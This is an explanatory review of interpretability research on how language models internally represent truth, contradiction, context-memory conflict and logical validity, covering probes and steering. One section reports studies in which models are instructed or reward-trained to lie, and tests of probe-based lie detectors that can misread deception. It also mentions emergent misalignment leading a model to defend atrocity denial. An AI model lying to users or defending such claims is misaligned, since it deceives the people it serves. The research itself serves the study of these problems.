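*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) studies contextual hallucinations, which are statements that a source text contradicts or does not support. One language model, the observer, reads a source followed by a continuation that another model wrote. A linear probe takes the observer's residual stream at the final full stop and predicts whether the source supports the last sentence. The researchers train only the probe, not the observer.

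Two of their datasets consist of news articles with summaries, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other, called XSum, from the BBC. In 1,000 examples from each, a version of GPT-4.1 replaced one sentence of the summary with a new one that either kept strictly to the article or contained an invented detail.

The third dataset, ContraTales, has 2,000 examples of purely logical conflict. The first sentence of each story states a fact about a character, several neutral sentences follow, and the last sentence is either consistent with the fact or contradicts it. In one story, Jack is bald and goes to the barber either for scalp oil or for a haircut. In another, Daniel can't swim and either watches the swimmers from a bench or swims laps to warm up.

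The researchers compared the probe with four simpler methods:

- word overlap, which measures how many words and short phrases in the continuation are missing from the source
- entity checking, which does the same for names of people, places and organisations
- semantic similarity, which compares the last sentence with the closest sentence in the source
- Lookback Lens, which measures how much each attention head attends to the source rather than to the continuation

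They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are unsupported) with recall (the share of unsupported sentences that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If half of the sentences are unsupported, a detector that flags every sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67 even though it doesn't distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones.

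On news, the probe scored 0.99 for CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.97 for XSum. Lookback Lens, the best of the simpler methods, scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower. On ContraTales, the probe scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the observer and up to 0.84 with the 27-billion version. Word overlap scored 0.66, entity checking 0.55 and Lookback Lens 0.48. If the two kinds of ending are equally common, the simpler methods did no better on logical contradictions than flagging every ending would, and the probe with the smaller observer did only somewhat better.

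Some of the difficulty seems to be that the observer doesn't readily represent the contradiction. When O'Neill and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter observer further on 1,000 correct ContraTales endings, with no contradictory ones, and then fitted a new probe, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

### Is it one direction for contradiction, or for added detail?

A sentence can be unsupported without being inconsistent. If an article doesn't mention what the mayor was wearing, a summary that says she wore a green coat adds a detail without contradicting the article. The prompt for the news datasets was to make up a detail that was not in the article, so a probe could do well on them by detecting additions alone.

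The transfer tests don't show whether the same direction covers both the invented details in the news datasets and the conflicts in ContraTales. A probe trained on one news dataset worked almost as well on the other, while word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42. This is good evidence that the probe does more than count new words. But the researchers did not report training a probe on news and testing it on ContraTales, or the reverse. The high scores from separate probes on news and ContraTales could therefore come from two different directions.

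Other results from the same study suggest that the news direction has a lot to do with novelty. The researchers ran a probe over a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They found no pattern in the highest-scoring passages, but nearly all the lowest-scoring ones repeated themselves, often word for word. So the low end of the scale, opposite "unsupported", seems to reflect repetition more than consistency.

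Steering produced the same contrast. The researchers took a probe direction from layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and added it once, at the start of generation, while the model summarised news articles. With a strong push towards "unsupported", GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and fewer than 5% were repetitive. With an equally strong push the other way, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% were repetitive. The direction clearly affects the output, but a model that keeps repeating itself has little chance to invent anything, so the lower hallucination rate is weak evidence that the model was checking its claims against the article. The paper describes no comparison with a random vector of the same size.

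To find out which parts of the observer produce the signal, the researchers used a method called gradient-times-activation. They calculated how much the probe's score would change for a small change in the residual stream (the gradient, *g*), and multiplied this by the vector *m* that a component adds:

contribution = *g* · *m*

For a probe on layer 10 of the 9-billion-parameter model, the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 pushed the score towards "unsupported" and the MLP in layer 9 pushed it the other way, on all three datasets. Individual attention heads showed no stable pattern. The paper calls this late-layer activity, but the model has 42 layers, so layers 7 to 9 are late only relative to the probe.

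The shared pattern might mean that the same components respond to contradictions and added details, but it could also come from an MLP that adds roughly the same vector to any text. The researchers averaged the contributions over the 100 highest-scoring examples in each dataset, without a matching average for supported sentences, so these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

An analysis of 35 hand-designed measurements suggests instead that detecting contradictions differs from detecting unsupported detail in news. For contradictions, the number of new names and phrases mattered much less, while attention from the last sentence to the most relevant part of the source mattered more. This makes sense because "Jack was going to the barber shop to get a haircut" contains nothing new that would reveal the contradiction. A model has to connect "haircut" with "bald". The study gives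 strong evidence that a linear probe can detect unsupported detail in news and moderate evidence that one can detect logical contradiction, but it doesn't establish that the two share a direction.

### When a passage contradicts what the model has learned

Context can also conflict with the model's memory, the knowledge stored in its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a common classification of knowledge conflicts into three kinds: between context and memory, between parts of the context, and within memory. The ContraTales stories contain the second kind. A conflict within memory shows up when a model answers the same question differently depending on the wording.

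Conflict between context and memory is the most studied kind. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked models questions without any supporting text to find their memorized answers. They then asked the same questions after a passage that supported either the memorized answer or a different one. They used probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer, to detect which kind of passage the prompt contained.

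In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were no better than guessing in the first few layers. The signal appeared around layer 8 and peaked at layer 14, with an accuracy of about 90%. After that, the outputs of the attention and MLP layers carried less information about the conflict, so later layers probably add little to the signal. The same team's fuller study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also found that the signal appeared in the middle layers and declined afterwards.

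These probes may be detecting that a passage is implausible, much as earlier truth probes do, rather than detecting a comparison between two candidate answers. Changing the answer in a passage usually makes the passage false, so a probe could succeed either way. Distinguishing these explanations would require passages that are equally false but don't bear on the question.

If there is a general signal for this kind of conflict, a probe trained in one setting should detect it in another. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. Yen changed a year in each short biography, then had the model split the biographies into separate claims. The model restored the original year in 108 of the 170 claims that contained a year when Yen invited it to correct mistakes, and in 4 of 186 when the instructions were neutral.

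Yen trained a conflict probe only on questions with altered passages, then used it to separate claims in which the model had restored the true year from claims in which it had copied the false one. The probe's AUC at the last layer was 0.98. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This result is less impressive when compared with random directions, 95% of which scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at the same layer. The two groups of claims differ in so many ways that a random direction often separates them well, though it may rank either group higher. After correcting for the number of layers tested, Yen found that the trained probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and even there the result depended on how the random directions were drawn. At layer 22, the probe scored 0.53.

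Yen also found an error that could affect other probing studies. The examples come in pairs that are almost identical, except that one contains a conflict and the other doesn't. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the probe is tested on a near-copy of a training example with the opposite label. At layer 8, this lowered accuracy to 24%, far below chance, compared with 56% when pairs were kept in the same set.

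Conflicts between facts in a model's memory may be resolved elsewhere. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) found that these conflicts often arise and are settled in the model's final layers. They suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts. Their interventions were much less effective for conflicts about real people and places than for synthetic ones.

### Which source the model follows

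A model can register a conflict and still answer from either the passage or its memory. In Llama 3 8B, probes that predicted which of the two the model would follow improved until layer 16, two layers after the conflict signal had peaked. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the conflict first and chooses between the sources afterwards. The order of the peaks is consistent with that reading, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on the conflict signal.

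Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied how the authority of a claim in the context affects whether a model follows the context or its memory. One prompt says, "The grass is definitely purple." Another calls the same claim an unverified rumour. When asked for the colour of the grass, Qwen2.5-7B chose the colour in the context 90% of the time after high-authority prompts and 14% after low-authority ones. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved the rate by only about one percentage point.

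The researchers looked for a direction that represents authority by averaging the difference between high- and low-authority prompts. They used only prompts in which the context gave the right colour, so the direction could not simply reflect conflict. They then took a pair of prompts about purple grass and exchanged how far each activation vector lay along this direction. If *s* is the direction, with length 1, and *h* is the activation vector, the change is

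*h*′ = *h* + (*z*ₒₜₕₑᵣ − *z*)*s*, where *z* = *s* · *h*

The rest of *h* stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, this inserts only values that occur naturally in the model.

Exchanging the values along this direction at eight layers reduced the gap between high- and low-authority prompts by 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. Fully reversing the gap would count as a 200% reduction, so on average each exchange moved the choice about a third of the way in Qwen and 15% of the way in OLMo. In Llama and OLMo, some control directions chosen to resemble the normal variation in activations reduced the gap nearly as much. These results suggest that the direction is one of several factors that affect the choice, with the strongest evidence in Qwen.

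It is also less general than its name suggests. For questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from materials reduced the gap by 57%, but one learned from colours reduced it by only 9%. For questions about states and countries, a direction learned on one set distinguished high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, yet swapping values along it at any single layer barely affected the answers. Shih and colleagues did not try several layers at once in that case, so they may have missed an effect spread across layers.

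According to *Memory vs. Context?*, an earlier study by Li and colleagues found that attention heads that seem to promote the context can swap roles with those that seem to promote memory when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A "context head" identified on one set of prompts may therefore not play the same role on another.

### How earlier sentences move the truth signal

If the context can change a model's answers, it may also change whether the model internally represents a claim as true. The truth directions that researchers find with simple factual statements might track what the model takes to be true given everything it has learned, or what is true for the speaker and world of the text it is continuing.

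The two readings usually agree. If a text has mentioned a banana painted red, both a well-informed reader and someone continuing the story would take "the banana is red" to be true. The readings differ when something stated as fact in the text contradicts what the model has learned.

Schouten and colleagues measured how premises placed before a claim affect the output of probes. In one set of examples, based on school science questions, the text might contain a question about whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, a premise that December is in New York's winter, and a claim that "June" is a correct or incorrect answer. The probes were trained without premises, but premises still changed their outputs. One probe on Llama 2 7B gave claims an average probability of 0.50 with no premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

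The researchers then labelled the premises as incorrect. If the model accepts whatever the text asserts, the probability should fall to 0.50 or below, because the premises no longer count as support. If it relies on what it learned in training, the probability should stay at 0.78, because the premises are in fact true. The probability fell to 0.59, much closer to the first prediction. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B, the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions showed a stronger tendency to accept what the text asserted.

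A second set of examples, each describing a picture the model can't see, shows that the probes don't always follow either rule. The text might say that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, and then claim that the children are wet. The same kind of probe gave supported claims an average of 0.67, and 0.71 when the text called the first description incorrect. The model had no knowledge of its own about the picture, so it probably failed to apply the word "incorrect", and the mention of water was enough to keep the score high.

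Irrelevant text also caused errors. On the science questions, replacing the premises with random characters changed the probe's output about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences changed it nearly as much. Training the probes on examples with premises roughly halved these errors.

Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction in its reasoning. In Llama 2 13B, they moved the activations of true premises towards "false" and read the probe at the claim that followed. The probe's estimate of the probability that the claim was true fell by at most about ten percentage points for claims the premises supported, and rose for claims they contradicted. The position of one sentence on the truth direction therefore helps determine the position of the next. This fits the co-occurrence account of the direction's origin, which suggests that the direction helps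 keep a text consistent.

### Truth or the expected answer?

Instructions to lie should separate the two readings, because the model's answer then has to differ from what it represents as true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label factual statements as true or false, with instructions to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one.

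Linear probes at the last token before the answer could predict which label the model would give under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Autoencoder features differed considerably between the deceptive and honest prompts, especially around layers 10 to 15 of Llama's 32, but only slightly between the honest and neutral ones. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its factual signal and that later layers reverse the answer.

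Their probes can't establish this, because each was trained to predict the model's answer under a single instruction. When a model lies about nearly every statement, its answer is almost always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. The probes would do equally well if the activations contained only the planned answer. The difference in features could also come from the instruction itself, since only one prompt tells the model that it is dishonest.

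*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in an experiment. A prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. When a speaker asks for it, the model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. A researcher might train a truth probe on the conversations with allies, where the model is honest. But in those conversations the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data doesn't determine which of them the probe will detect.

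Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, the first for the truth and the second for the expected answer, and each is 1 or −1. With an ally, the vector is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A probe with weights (2, 1) and a probe with weights (1, 2) both classify these perfectly. With a rival, the vector is (1, −1) when the first number is 1. The first probe scores it 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct, and the second scores it 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Training the probe on both kinds of conversation removes the ambiguity, because only the first number predicts the truth in both.

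Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 at the final layer when tested on rivals, meaning that it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's result does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or represent it as false. The first probe would have scored 0.994 as a detector of the expected answer.

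A second, more worrying result shows that comparisons between conditions can depend on which probe is used. Jayabahu gave an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a new probe trained on the ally conversations scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on allies. A researcher who used only the new probe would have reported a large reversal inside the model.

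The prompt stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have been reading a copy of it rather than anything like a judgement. That probe was also trained on about twice as much data as the other one. Jayabahu therefore shows that a reversed score doesn't prove that the activations no longer encode the truth, but it doesn't show that any earlier report of a reversal was wrong.

### When a conversation reverses the signal

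Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals that are harder to explain in this way. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model both answers in turn and measured how far the "Yes" or "No" lay along a factuality direction. Their margin adds up the differences:

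margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer)

A negative margin means that the direction ranks the false answers above the true ones.

The researchers first used a prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model then gives wrong answers in two examples. With this prompt, the margin for basic science questions turned negative. This could be the problem that Jayabahu describes, since the researchers had found the direction using ordinary prompts, where the true answer is also the expected one. They therefore found a new direction using questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. The true and expected answers differ in half of this data, and the new direction has to track the true answer.

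The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative, even with the new direction. The model's answers changed in the same way:

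| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute, which is one reason the researchers included the chakras.

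Several variations suggest that the reversal depends on the part the model is playing:

- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed, although the story contained plenty of false claims.
- When the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras, the margin moved most of the way back towards zero but did not become positive.

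A lasting change in what the model takes to be true would not reverse within one message. These results fit the second reading better, provided "the text" means the current speaker's view rather than every sentence on the page. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account based on role-play.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may grow as models get better at adapting to context. It also affects steering. A direction that made the model more likely to answer Yes to questions about chakras in an empty context made it more likely to answer No after the conversation. For the questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after. (These experiments used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, so they don't show that the reversed factuality direction caused the change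 in answers.)

### True for the character or true for the model

Other experiments with role-play found much less movement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They applied truth probes to false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

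Training the model on 300 answers in character made it adopt the identity almost perfectly, but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model defended the claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same period. Prompting alone also left the truth signal largely intact. The role did have some influence, since the claims still scored higher than false claims the character would have rejected on the same topics.

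More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. The scores shifted most in a model with emergent misalignment, an effect in which training on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Although this training did not involve historical characters, it raised the scores of false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended such claims 56% of the time.

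It isn't clear why the probe barely moved for Darwin but reversed for chakras. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put it in the model's answer, but moving the claims to the model's side made little difference to the results for the historical characters. Whether the pretence is explicit may matter more. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin makes it explicit, as the science-fiction story did, but nobody in the chakra conversation says they are pretending. The studies also used different models and probes.

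von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the choice of probe directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. A response counted as false if it contradicted what the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In the hardest test, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight existing probes failed.

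To find out what those probes detect instead, the researchers built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- The character's belief: the prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model whether Nora would say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

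Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests, so some of the evidence for the second reading may come from probes that track likelihood or obedience, both of which change with the context.

The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including correct and incorrect answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the others, even under the character prompts. So when a model plays a flat-earther, its activations still linearly encode what the assistant would say about the Earth. The activations can represent both the speaker's view and the model's usual one, and a probe's training data determine which it detects. But von Klinski and colleagues induced their characters with one-line prompts, and a probe that works under those prompts could still reverse in a long conversation about chakras.

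## How plausibility interferes with judging whether an argument is valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. Validity is therefore a matter of consistency with the context, since anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but denies its conclusion contradicts themselves. It does not depend on whether the conclusion is actually true. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two arguments:

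- Everything with fins lives in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. This is valid, but the conclusion is false.
- Flowers all need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The same reasoning about cows would make cows flowers.

People are more likely to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias or the content effect, and Evans, Barston and Pollard documented it in a 1983 experiment. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported the same bias in language models.

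### Measuring the bias

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) looked for the cause of this bias in the activations of ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each premise takes one of four forms (all, some, no, some … not), and the categories can appear in four orders, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 types. A valid conclusion exists for 27 of them.

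The researchers filled each type with ten sets of words, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one, for 1,280 arguments in total. "Plausible" here means factually true, so "Some dogs are canines" is plausible and "Some dogs are cats" is implausible, with no degrees in between.

If A is a model's accuracy on one group of arguments, the content effect is

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

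It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to the answers and 1 if plausibility determines them completely. The formula is easier to read in terms of how often the model answers "valid". For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures are:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% | 39.1 points |
| Invalid argument | 32.5% | 2.0% | 30.5 points |

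The average difference is 34.8 points, so CE = 0.348. A general tendency to answer "valid" would raise the figures in both columns, so it would not count as a content effect.

When the models answered immediately, the content effect ranged from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B. When they wrote out their reasoning first (chain of thought), the effect ranged from −0.006 to 0.147.

### How closely the two directions align

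In a separate task, the models judged 1,056 conclusions on their own as true or false. Bertolazzi and colleagues then computed a difference of means for each task, as in the work on truth directions, using the activations at the last token before the answer:

v(validity) = μ("valid") − μ("invalid")

v(plausibility) = μ("true") − μ("false")

Each μ is the average activation for prompts to which the model gave that answer, correct or not. This was meant to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

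The researchers compared the vectors only in layers where adding or subtracting them could reverse more than 75% of the model's answers. These were mostly late layers. In the two models they discuss most, the average cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.48 to 0.64. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity close to 0.

They ran two controls. In one, the task was to classify requests as harmful or harmless. In the other, it was to decide which of two terms names the broader category, using the same ten sets of words as the syllogisms. The vectors from these tasks had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector. So the validity and plausibility vectors don't align merely because both judgments have two possible answers or use the same words.

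Models with more closely aligned vectors also tended to be more biased. A regression on 57 combinations of model, prompting style and wording gave

CE ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 × (1 for an immediate answer, 0 for chain of thought)

plus a small adjustment for each model. An increase of 0.1 in similarity goes with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. The relationship is statistically significant (*p* = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.100 to 1.014 for the coefficient of similarity. Skipping the written reasoning goes with a larger increase of 0.188.

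Some of this correlation could come from grouping the arguments by the model's own answers. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid, so the validity vector partly reflects plausibility. Even if the model represented the two properties along perpendicular directions of equal strength, this imbalance alone would produce a similarity of about 0.45, and the alignment would be a result of the bias rather than its cause.

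With chain-of-thought prompting, the two shares are almost equal, at 53% and 49%, so this effect would produce a similarity of only about 0.04. Yet across the ten models, the alignment did not differ significantly between the two prompting styles (*p* = 0.625). Something else must therefore keep the vectors aligned, and it can be present when the content effect is almost gone.

### Steering one judgement with the other direction

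Bertolazzi and colleagues next added the plausibility vector when a model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer, and in Qwen3-4B it reversed about half. The validity vector could also reverse judgements about whether a statement was true.

This shows that the plausibility vector can affect validity judgements. But a vector that meant only "answer yes" would have the same effect, whatever the argument was about. The researchers used the harmlessness and category vectors as controls for the alignment, but they don't report using them to steer validity judgements.

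### A shared "yes"?

The validity and plausibility vectors might share only a general signal of assent, since calling a statement true or an argument valid endorses it. The controls don't rule this out, because calling a request harmless or one category broader than another doesn't endorse anything.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates this. Let the first number in a vector stand for assent, the second for validity and the third for plausibility:

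v(validity) = (1, 1, 0)

v(plausibility) = (1, 0, 1)

The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, which is within the range that Bertolazzi and colleagues found, even though the parts specific to validity and plausibility do not overlap. Either vector would also steer both judgements, because both vectors push towards assent.

There is good evidence that models have such a signal. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, with A for support and B for oppose. They took the direction along which the activations varied most. The same direction separated right from wrong answers about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.995 with its position along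 a truth axis computed from the alphabet task. Two quite different directions can separate the same two clusters, so the correlation doesn't show that these two are nearly identical. Steering along the direction from the value statements also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, even though the answers there were M and N instead of A and B.

Lu and colleagues did not test validity, and they describe the direction as representing both assent and what is good. If it represented both, harmlessness should also align with validity, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not find that. A narrower signal of assent fits both studies better.

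The validity and plausibility tasks could share an internal signal even though they use different answer words. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that steering along truth directions worked about equally well whether the permitted answers were yes and no or true and false. When the models could answer in any words, they sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a word and the position of an option in the prompt. In both of Bertolazzi and colleagues' main tasks, the affirmative option came first. But position can't explain much of the alignment, because "hypernym" (the broader category) also came first in the category task, and that task's vector hardly aligned with the validity vector.

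The vectors' position, just before the answer, also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model whether a statement is correct changes its truth direction, but that the direction stays close to the original if the prompt leaves out the final cue to answer. The alignment might therefore be weaker at the end of the argument. Jayabahu recommends separating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer. For example, half of the prompts could ask whether the argument is *invalid*, so that "yes" rejects it. If the alignment came only from answering "yes", it should reverse on those prompts.

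### Removing validity without removing knowledge

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, come closest to separating validity from the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B short arguments about everyday objects. One invalid example starts from a pink desk and the rule that the desk is pink if it is cool, and concludes that it must be cool. The models had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. The researchers then searched each layer for the smallest set of directions that would preserve the answers when they removed everything else. If the columns of U are those directions and μ is the average activation on neutral text, the two interventions are

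keep only these directions: *h*′ = μ + UUᵀ(*h* − μ)

remove only these directions: *h*′ = *h* − UUᵀ(*h* − μ)

Two directions at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, were enough for judging validity. Keeping only these directions preserved an average accuracy of 99% on the main test arguments, and removing them reduced it to 51%. The same happened with arguments made of invented words, where real-world plausibility can't help. Removing the directions largely left unchanged the accuracy on factual questions, word recall and multiplication. The factual questions also used 1 and 2 as answers, so the directions do not simply encode the answer "1".

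In the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the directions reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 0% when the answers were 1 and 2, but had no effect when the answers were A and B. This is a reason for caution about the vectors of Bertolazzi and colleagues, which also come from late layers.

The study shows that models can represent validity separately from factual knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a shared signal in the middle layers for accepting a claim. The factual questions required models to choose between two answers rather than judge a claim. One control task did require models to judge statements that follow from a chain of premises about invented categories, and removing the directions impaired performance on it. That could be because the task requires logical inference or because it requires accepting a claim. Kean and Boix-Adsera also did not measure the content effect,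 since they used statements such as "the desk is cool", which are neither plausible nor implausible.

Assent would explain why the two vectors overlap, but it leaves open how plausibility influences judgements of validity, which is the content effect. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of syllogisms, suggests one mechanism. It found a circuit that processes the form of the argument, and additional attention heads that carry commonsense knowledge and partly contaminate the result. On this account, a model can represent validity and plausibility separately and still be biased, because both affect its answer.

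### Reducing the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues built a debiasing vector from the average activation in each task, regardless of the answer:

v(debias) = μ(validity task) − μ(plausibility task)

They added 1.5 times this vector at one layer while the model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the paper's main table gives the same 96.7% for chain of thought, so it may be an error.

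The researchers take this as support for their account because the vector is meant to separate validity from plausibility. But the vector contains every average difference between the two tasks, including differences in the instructions and in whether premises are present, so it may work by making the prompt look more like a question about logic. They also chose the layer by how well the intervention worked there, which probably makes the results somewhat better than they would be on new arguments.

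With other steering methods, a correction for bias can easily become a push towards one answer. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activation for wrong judgements from the average for correct ones. Adding this vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. So it acted more like a preference for "invalid" than a signal for good reasoning. Psychologists have debated a similar point about people. One paper cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* has a title describing belief bias as "a response bias effect".

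Valentino and colleagues got better results by comparing each argument's activations with those of labelled examples to choose the direction of the push. Accuracy in Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to move activations towards those the model has for abstract arguments, such as "All X need Y". Their score, which is accuracy multiplied by one minus the bias, rose from an average of 58.1% to 97.0% across six models.

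Both methods rely on examples labelled valid or invalid, so part of the improvement comes from classifiers the researchers supplied. But those classifiers used only the models' activations, so the models must have contained more information about validity than their answers reflected.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) argue that plausibility also overrides the premises when models answer questions about cause and effect. They used 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, a probe on the activations recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that the answers follow common sense, because a model that always followed common sense would be wrong almost every time, whereas one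 that always answered "No" would score 52.5%.

Nobody has shown why models learn to mix validity with plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. If the text contains few valid arguments for false conclusions, training would do little to separate the two properties. They did not test this, but an experiment could vary how often such arguments appear in the training data.

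## How one feature can feed different later computations

In the banana question, the feature for discordant statements leads to the answer "No". But false claims also appear when a model proofreads an essay, continues a novel or predicts what a program will print, and "No" would be useless there. Knowing which texts activate a feature is therefore not enough to tell what it does. The feature acts by promoting or suppressing later features, and the rest of the prompt helps determine which of those become active.

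### A feature for errors in code

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. When they gave the model a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable misspelled as "rihgt", one of the roughly one million features in their smallest autoencoder became active at the misspelling.

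The same feature was active on similar bugs in two other programming languages, C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. The misspelled variable conflicts with the context, because the rest of the function uses a different name, while division by zero breaks a rule the model must already know. So the feature responds to both kinds of inconsistency when they occur in code.

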